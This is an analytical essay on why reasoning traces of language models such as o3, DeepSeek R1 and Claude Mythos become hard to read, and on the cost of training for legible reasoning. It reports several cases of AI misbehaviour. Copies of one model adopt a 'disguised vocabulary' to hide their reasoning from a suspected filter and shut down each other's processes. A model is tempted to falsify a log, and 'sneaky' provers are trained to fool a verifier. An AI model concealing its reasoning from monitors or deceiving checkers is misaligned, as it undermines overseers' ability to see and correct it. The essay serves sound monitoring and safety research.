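Token counts are easier to interpret. In a 2026 essay, 1a3orn gave DeepSeek V3.2 puzzles about the order of events named after animals. A program can generate any number of these, so the model almost certainly hadn't seen any particular puzzle before. The traces began in fairly complete sentences and grew terser. Words such as "is" and "are" became less common, and the model more often left out the space after punctuation, as in "1,2,3,4".

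In one trace, the DeepSeek model assigned each animal an abbreviation, but this didn't save tokens. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" take two. "Ct" and "Bd" take one token each, the same as "Cat" and "Bird". A later passage took 92 tokens with the abbreviations and 89 with the full words. The odd text looks like compression because DeepSeek had penalised long traces during training.

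Lee and colleagues had found something similar when they told models to abbreviate. Leaving out letters saves effort for a person writing notes by hand, but it saves a model computation only if it reduces the number of tokens. This fits 1a3orn's view that DeepSeek V3.2 is imitating hurried human notes.

The occasional Chinese in the traces supports this. Most of it makes sense in context, such as 至少 ("at least") in the middle of an English deduction. But a few times 1a3orn saw nonsensical characters that sounded like the correct ones, as in the typing error 也不知到. There is no particular reason to expect such errors in a newly invented language.

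This is good evidence about where the wording came from, but weaker evidence about what the wording does now. A model building a new code out of human text would probably inherit some human errors too. The token count comes from a single passage and covers only abbreviations. Three extra tokens in 89 are also too few for a length penalty to have much effect. Leaving out "is" and "the" does save tokens, as the experiments with terse prompts showed. DeepSeek V3.2 may therefore be compressing its reasoning somewhat, using human methods that don't always work for a model.

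1a3orn also asks whether anyone has invented a new language to solve a problem that wasn't about language. Lojban, a constructed language meant to be less ambiguous than natural ones, has not featured in important scientific discoveries. People more often add a notation, as they did for calculus.

Readers objected that people use language mostly to communicate, so their usage can change only so far before others stop understanding them, while a trace has no such audience. They also pointed to mathematical and programming languages as inventions that help with other problems. Another objection was that a model doesn't need to set out to invent a language, because training continually adjusts how it represents each token, so its usage can drift without becoming more efficient. 1a3orn agrees that drift is a separate possibility, which the essay doesn't argue against, but considers it unlikely,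 partly because of how models are pretrained and midtrained.

Another reader pointed out that dense private notes can be in English and still be nearly impossible for anyone else to follow. Schoen strongly agreed, and thinks this is the most likely way for traces to stop being useful as evidence of misaligned behaviour without the model trying to hide anything. So even if 1a3orn is right that the shorthand is human, people may not be able to read it.

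### Claude Mythos 5's card-game notation

The best candidate for a more compact code comes from Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this model and Claude Fable 5 describes a review of several hundred thousand training attempts. The review found illegible reasoning in a few kinds of task, worst in a card puzzle. Near the end of training, the model started the puzzle in understandable language, but in most attempts with long reasoning the text gradually became incomprehensible.

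The published example seems to be from a solitaire game in which the player can set a few cards aside in spare cells. Some of it can be decoded. "K♣→t2" apparently moves the king of clubs to the second column. The trace also contains "{6♠}+2", then "{6♠ 9♥}+1", then "{6♠ 9♥ 4♣}-FULL". There must be three cells, and the brackets list the cards in them. In English, "{6♠ 9♥}+1" might be "The six of spades and the nine of hearts are in the cells, so one cell is free." That sentence has 18 words and the notation has eight symbols, so the notation would probably save tokens even if each suit symbol took three.

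*The Slogan Strikes Again*, an essay about compression and intelligence, argues that Mythos taught itself a new language for this puzzle by identifying the relevant objects and the moves they allow, then creating terms for them. The essay compares this to the invention of groups in mathematics, which let mathematicians recognise a group in a new field and apply everything they already knew about groups. It also says that Mythos used its language to play "much more efficiently than it could have done in English text", and suggests that limits on reasoning tokens during training were the likely cause.

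The essay offers no measurements to support the claim about efficiency. A test would compare how many tokens Mythos uses, and how often it wins, when it reasons in the notation and when it reasons in plain English. The transcript contains a lot of text that a compressed language wouldn't need, including rows of skull emojis at dead ends, a long scream and the German curse "verdammt". Hyphens replace most of the spaces between words, which probably adds tokens, since many tokenisers combine a space with the word after it but treat a hyphen separately.

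The useful part of the notation is mostly what people already use, such as suit symbols for cards, arrows for moves and curly brackets for sets. It looks like the kind of small addition to an existing language that 1a3orn considers normal, surrounded by hurried notes and outbursts.

It isn't clear why the text deteriorates in long attempts. Compression is most useful there, because the model may be running out of space. But a long attempt also gives a model more time to start producing useless text. Other models sometimes get stuck repeating text, which suggests that this happens.

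Similar but milder text appears in Claude Sonnet 5. Its system card, quoted in *Claude Sonnet 5 Is Not Frontier But Has Its Uses*, reports occasional "highly-compressed reasoning" that is somewhat hard to follow, for example on a math problem. "Compressed" here describes how the text reads, and text can look compressed without using fewer tokens. DeepSeek's "Dg", for example, takes more tokens than "Dog".

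Copies of Mythos 5 did once decide to change their wording, but to conceal their reasoning rather than to save tokens. According to Anthropic, several copies were accidentally sharing a working directory and began shutting down one another's processes. Some wrongly assumed that a keyword filter was reading their reasoning and causing the shutdowns, so they decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". In general, Mythos 5 was worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, at hiding its intentions from a monitor that read its reasoning.

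### Asking o3 what its words mean

If o3's odd words have stable meanings, the model might be able to explain them. The test with the phrase beginning "marinade parted illusions overshadow" was one of several attempts by nostalgebraist to get an explanation from it. Most of the others were more complicated, and none succeeded.

Schoen was also surprised that OpenAI's models react as if they had never seen this language. But he argues that this doesn't show whether they can use it while reasoning, since they handle the user's prompt, the reasoning and the final answer as separate channels. nostalgebraist replies that o3 also failed to recognise the words when it repeated them in its own trace, where only one channel was involved. However, nostalgebraist isn't fully convinced by this evidence, and Schoen thinks it would be hard to interpret even without separate channels.

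Schoen's objection is a good one. A better test would take an unfinished trace, replace one odd word with another, and let o3 continue. Changing "vantage" to "marinade" should affect the next steps if "vantage" stood for something the model relied on, but should make little difference if the words were interchangeable filler.

Schoen and nostalgebraist disagree less about what the words do than their argument suggests. Both dismiss the repetitive loops, but Schoen thinks some of the odd words are useful in some contexts, and that it would obviously be a bad idea to delete words like "Myself" and "Redwood" where they refer to something. Similarly, nostalgebraist expects that removing the odd vocabulary entirely would harm o3's performance, because training produced a way of working that includes it. Many uses fall between a row of fifty "illusions" and a clear statement like "watchers might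 check", and these are hard to classify by reading.

### Deleting and paraphrasing the words

There appears to be no published experiment that deletes or paraphrases o3's odd words and measures how well it then performs. Such an experiment would also be hard to interpret because, as Jozdien noted, deleting the words removes any information they conveyed but also leaves the model with unfamiliar text and fewer forward passes.

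Deleting a model's odd words can lower its accuracy even if those words aren't a better language for reasoning. Suppose a model gets 80 percent of problems right with its odd words and 72 percent after someone deletes them (these numbers are invented). If a copy of the model retrained on traces without the words gets 79 percent, at least seven of the eight points were probably lost because the context was unfamiliar. If another copy, retrained with dots in place of the words, gets 80 percent, the last point probably came from the extra forward passes. A drop that remained after retraining would show that the words carry something useful, but not that they work better than plain English.

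Jozdien also tested whether readability was related to accuracy without deleting any text, collecting 100 answers to each of 100 questions. He compared only answers to the same question, so the result couldn't be explained by hard questions producing both gibberish and errors. Overall, readability had almost no relationship with accuracy, though on many individual questions it seemed to help or hurt. Jozdien still thinks the paper contains some evidence that models make use of illegible reasoning, but faulty servers may have contaminated this evidence too.

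In the discussion of *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, Jozdien and nostalgebraist distinguish two ways gibberish could "help". The model might answer better with the gibberish than with that part of the reasoning left out, or better than with readable reasoning in its place. nostalgebraist's repeat of the R1 experiment, which produced readable traces and better answers, is evidence only about the second comparison. nostalgebraist suspects that R1's gibberish was also no better than leaving it out, but didn't test this. A test could cut off each trace where it becomes illegible and make the model answer.

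The claim that models have found a better language is true only if odd text works better than readable reasoning. But as Jozdien points out, if a model can use text that people can't monitor, that is a safety problem even if plain English would work better.

Retraining a model on altered traces avoids much of the problem of unfamiliar text. In April 2026, Anthropic used this approach to check whether Claude Mythos Preview's traces contained hidden information. For example, a model could store one bit by choosing a bulleted list over a numbered one, then use that bit later.

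Anthropic took 9,000 math traces from a version of the model that had completed most of its reinforcement learning. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, paraphrased them, which should have erased most information hidden in the choice of words or punctuation. Anthropic then trained one copy of the base model on the original traces and another on the paraphrases. On an internal math test with 16 attempts per question, the two performed about equally well. The exact wording of the traces seems to have contributed little to performance.

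These traces were already in ordinary language, so the experiment tested for a hidden code, not for whether odd words are useful. It could also miss a code that a base model can't learn from 9,000 examples, because neither copy could then use the code and their scores would match even if the original model depended on it. Anthropic used an earlier version of the model to save resources and argued that encoded reasoning would appear gradually, so the final version should be similar. But Mythos 5's card-game reasoning became illegible near the end of training, which suggests that an earlier version can differ from the final one.

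The same procedure would be more informative on the card puzzle. A capable model could probably translate much of the notation into English, and Anthropic could then compare accuracy and length after training on each version. This would be harder with o3's traces, because a paraphraser that doesn't understand "vantage illusions parted" has to copy the phrase, guess its meaning or leave it out. Schoen would like researchers to train a model to turn drifted traces back into plain language. If that worked, they could replace o3's words instead of deleting them.

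The table compares the evidence with 1a3orn's six explanations and with imitation of human shorthand.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Better language | More information per token | Lower entropy in Qwen3's mostly readable traces; odd text untested |
| Better language | Fewer tokens for the same work | No saving from DeepSeek V3.2's abbreviations in one passage; Mythos 5's notation untested |
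| Better language | Plain English costs tokens or accuracy, even after retraining | Similar accuracy with Mythos Preview's readable traces; odd text untested |
| Human shorthand | The text contains human habits that save no tokens | Found in DeepSeek V3.2 |
| Spandrel | Deleting the words costs little after retraining | Untested |
| Context refresh | Other filler of the same length works as well | Untested |
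| Concealment | The words are more common when someone may be watching | o3 used them more on science questions than in scheming tests |
| Drift | Meanings change without any gain in efficiency | Some of o3's words changed their use; efficiency untested |
| Conflicting habits | The words don't increase much during training | Several of o3's odd words became much more common |

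## What it costs to train for readable traces

If models reason better in text that people can't read, training them to write readable text should lower their accuracy or raise the number of tokens they need. Several developers have tried to make traces readable, so there is some evidence. But a loss of accuracy wouldn't prove that the unreadable text was better for reasoning, because training for readability also changes other things.

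### DeepSeek's language reward

DeepSeek's language consistency reward is the share of a trace's words that are in the target language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this was added directly to the rest of the reward. Leaving out the reward for correct formatting, if a correct answer earns 1 and the target language is English, a correct attempt whose trace is 95 percent English earns 1.95. A wrong attempt written entirely in English earns 1.

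To measure how this reward affects performance, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model had learned from the same starting examples as R1 and also tended to mix languages. Without the reward, its traces became steadily less consistent in language. With the reward, they stayed consistent, math scores were comparable, and coding scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek calls this "a slight degradation" and accepted it because people prefer readable traces. It published the scores as curves and did not give a figure for the drop.

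We would expect a small loss if mixing languages helps the model reason, but also if mixing is useless, because the extra reward interferes with learning. Suppose all 16 of the model's attempts at a question are wrong, and one contains a few Chinese words. An outcome-only reward would give every attempt an advantage of zero, so the model would learn nothing from the question. With the language reward, the mixed attempt gets −3.87, however few Chinese words it contains. The other 15 each get +0.26 for being in pure English, so training reinforces them even though they are wrong.

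The reward might also penalise harmless text. Depending on how DeepSeek counts words, English keywords in a Chinese trace about a program could count as foreign, which might explain why only coding performance fell. A slight gap between two training runs could also be chance. 1a3orn adds that the result doesn't show whether the model is developing a new language or using existing ones. If the model were copying a human mathematician's bilingual notes word for word, the reward would still penalise them, and performance might still fall.

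The scores of the full-sized models suggest that any cost is small compared with the effects of other training choices. These are percentages of problems solved:

| Test | R1-Zero | After readable examples | After reinforcement learning with the language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese math olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
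| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

R1 ended 16 points ahead of R1-Zero in coding, the area where the smaller model had lost ground, but 9 points behind on the Chinese olympiad and 4 behind on science questions. These gaps don't measure how training for readability affects performance, because the two models differ in much more than wording. R1-Zero's training took about two and a half times as much compute as R1's, while R1 learned from a wider range of data, including some of R1-Zero's traces. DeepSeek attributes the drop after training on readable examples to the small number of examples.

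### Holding a bilingual model to one language

A more direct test is to stop a model that already mixes languages from doing so. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, did this with QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba reasoning model. When they gave it the MATH-500 problems in Chinese, 77 percent of its responses switched language at least once, although only about 4 percent of the tokens were not in Chinese. They then prevented it from producing any English words, while still allowing mathematical notation. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 of the 500 problems, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017).

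Some of the switches look efficient. The English word "undefined" is one token and has a clear meaning in mathematics, while the two Chinese equivalents take two tokens each and are more ambiguous. The model also used English for technical terms such as "polynomial long division", for stock phrases such as "wait a minute", and for the heading above its final answer. Sometimes it switched languages completely when it was stuck, but it often still failed to solve the problem.

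However, the same model did about equally well overall when it received the problems in English, where it switched language in only 0.6 percent of cases. Mixing therefore beat Chinese alone on this test but had no clear advantage over English alone. On fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, the model did better when restricted to Chinese than when free to mix. Li and colleagues suggest this is because such questions mostly appear in Chinese in the training data. The simplest explanation for these results is that the model reasons best in whichever human language it learned the subject in, but doesn't always use that language.

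Li and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from the model's hidden states whether a switch would help. They labelled each switch by running the model with and without it and checking whether the final answer changed. Using the classifier to block or force switches raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 points on the entrance exam questions. The gains were modest and varied a lot between the five random splits of the data (standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1).

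Li and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that some switches help, but not their stronger conclusion that mixing is a deliberate strategy. They acknowledge that blocking words may itself reduce performance. QwQ had learned to write "wait a minute" before checking its work, and the block removed the phrase without teaching the model a Chinese replacement. Retraining would be a fairer test than blocking words, just as it would be fairer than deleting o3's odd words. They also found, in saved versions of another model, that mixing increased during reinforcement learning and that mixed attempts did better than single-language attempts at the same question. In that case, training would reinforce mixing whether or not it caused the success.

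The language reward may not have reduced mixing in the full-sized R1. In Li and colleagues' tests with Chinese problems, R1 mixed languages in 27 percent of responses and R1-Zero in 11 percent, the opposite of what DeepSeek described. They suspect their results differed because they always took the model's most likely token instead of sampling. They also ran both models through OpenRouter, the service whose providers had distorted earlier results on R1.

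A bilingual reader can follow the mixed traces, so even if the full 5.6-point loss is real, it comes from requiring a single language, not from requiring readability.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

OpenAI measured a larger trade-off between accuracy and readability in 2024, before it had released any reasoning models. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer as the model solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily trained model's solutions as on those from less heavily trained models, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier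 Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Some of the extra errors may be due to length, since a long solution is hard to check in 45 seconds even if every line is clear.

To keep solutions legible, Kirchner and colleagues had the model (the prover) play a game against a much smaller one (the verifier), pretrained with about a thousandth of the compute. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The prover then tries to convince it, either with correct solutions (the helpful role) or with wrong ones (the sneaky role). The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so old tricks stop working. The verifier should ideally accept all the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and reject every wrong solution that a similar prover could write (soundness).

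After several rounds, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. But the prover gained only half as much accuracy as the model trained for correctness alone. A later paper reports 60 percent accuracy for the prover and 80 percent for the other model. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a "legibility tax".

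Much of the tax may come from the game itself. Let V′ be a solution's verifier score minus the average score for that batch. In the helpful role, the reward was

- V′ if the solution is correct and V′ is above zero
- −V′ if the solution is wrong and V′ is above zero
- −1 if V′ is zero or below, whether or not the solution is correct

A correct solution that scores just below average therefore gets −1, while a wrong one with a V′ of 0.3 gets only −0.3. Kirchner and colleagues chose this reward because training went worse when they put correctness first. The helpful prover also lost accuracy towards the end of each round, possibly because it shared its weights with one trained to give wrong solutions.

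The model also had no separate space for reasoning, so it had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text that the verifier judged. Kirchner and colleagues say this may make the trade-off look worse than it has to be, and suggest letting one model reason freely and another rewrite the result.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) worked with Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model. They trained a solver for correctness alone, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a smaller verifier could check them, while keeping the same answer. On 1,024 school math problems, the solver got 57.0 percent right and the translated solutions 56.9 percent. Their version of the original prover-verifier game, in which one model does both jobs, got 22.3 percent. Kim and Lee note that the single model might have done better with room to reason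 before writing its solution.

So a readable explanation doesn't have to reduce accuracy if the model writes it after solving the problem. But the explanation takes extra tokens and doesn't make the original reasoning readable. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the solver's answer, but a translation could reach that answer through different steps. They observed that translation made the text shorter and more structured, but they didn't test whether people found it easier to check.

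### OpenAI's and Anthropic's traces

Training on traces may have made the traces of OpenAI's o3 harder to read. The model's repetitive loops were much rarer before safety training. That training used deliberative alignment, which OpenAI describes as having a model reason about its safety policies before it responds to a potentially unsafe request. Schoen says this included supervised training on the traces themselves, in which the model learns to imitate example reasoning. The increase in loops surprised him because he had understood from OpenAI that safety training had little effect on how readable the traces were.

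The cause isn't certain, because OpenAI has released only a few of the earlier traces, and the two versions of o3 also differ in what they reason about, which could affect how often loops appear. In the test that tempts the model to falsify a log, OpenAI found that the share of traces discussing grading or oversight fell from 54.9 percent before safety training to 2.7 percent in the released model.

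The earlier traces were not easy to read either. In the discussion of *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight*, a forum version of the same study, one of the researchers describes them as "compatible with many mutually exclusive stories" about why the model did what it did.

According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has said that it used reinforcement learning directly on the traces of its earlier reasoning models and stopped with Claude 4.5. Later models still learned from the older models' traces, and graders accidentally saw some of several models' reasoning. The graders had no instructions about how to treat that reasoning, but they may still give an attempt a lower score if its trace is muddled.

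Before this accident became known, nostalgebraist had used the newer Claude models to test the claim that reinforcement learning makes traces unreadable unless developers prevent it. If the claim were true, these models should have become harder to read once Anthropic stopped training their traces directly, but at the time they hadn't. This seemed to show that a good starting point was enough to keep traces readable. Schoen now thinks that explanation deserves less weight. He suspects that graders have seen some of the reasoning in every Claude model, and that this mattered more than the deliberate training.

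The table sets out what is publicly known about the models in this argument.

| Model | Known influences on the wording | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reward for output format only | Mixed languages, hard to read |
| R1 | Readable examples and a language reward | Mostly fluent |
| o3 before safety training | None known | Odd vocabulary, few loops |
| Released o3 | Supervised training on traces | Odd vocabulary, many loops |
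| Claude models before 4.5 | Reinforcement learning on traces | Readable |
| Claude 4.5 and later | Older models' traces, and accidental exposure to graders in several models | Readable at first, clipped in some later models |

Comparing Claude with o3 isn't a good way to measure what models lose when they are trained for readable traces, because the two come from different companies and differ in pretraining, reinforcement learning tasks and probably length penalties. Within Anthropic's own models, inheritance and accidental exposure happened together, so outsiders can't separate their effects. Comparing the two versions of o3 is more useful because both come from the same training run, but safety training changed the model's behaviour as well as its wording. Only DeepSeek's small experiment varied the reward for wording and kept the rest of the training the same.

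### Whether readability has to cost anything

1a3orn thinks better reinforcement learning would have improved both the clarity of o3's traces and its performance. Claude's traces seemed both shorter and easier to understand. Companies pay for every token, so they have a reason to cut text that does nothing, and 1a3orn expects OpenAI to do so. nostalgebraist claims more cautiously that, at current levels of ability, the need to perform well doesn't strongly determine how readable a trace is. Yu and colleagues' experiments on small models fit this view, since clear starting examples improved both the traces and the accuracy.

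Schoen suspects that polished English in a trace comes from pressure on the trace. Schoen points out that a length penalty should at least make a model drop small words, writing "linter complaining" instead of "The linter is complaining", but Claude's traces didn't seem to do even this. The argument assumes that Anthropic used a substantial length penalty, and outsiders don't know whether it did. The argument also fits Fable 5 less well, because that model does clip its sentences. When OpenAI's newer models began to write cleaner traces, 1a3orn's theory suggested that the company had fixed a fault, whereas Schoen suspected new pressure on the text.

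He also cites Kirchner and colleagues as evidence that the problem predates reasoning models. The accuracy gap they found is weak evidence that training for legibility must reduce accuracy, given the design of the game and Kim and Lee's later result. Their experiment in training for correctness alone supports him better. That model started from clear, human-written mathematics and its solutions still became unintelligible, so a good starting point isn't always enough. But Kirchner and colleagues kept training until solutions reached the maximum length, and they note that an earlier version would have been more legible and less accurate. They also didn't test whether the unintelligible text contributed to the gain in accuracy.

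The two sides disagree less about accuracy than the argument suggests. Schoen says that a developer can get both readable traces and good performance by training for both, and he expects there are cheap fixes that wouldn't greatly reduce performance. He doubts that companies will apply them carefully or check what else the fixes change. He worries most that training a trace to be readable may make it worse evidence of what the model is doing. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* warns that training on outputs or traces can make the text look better without making it more informative.
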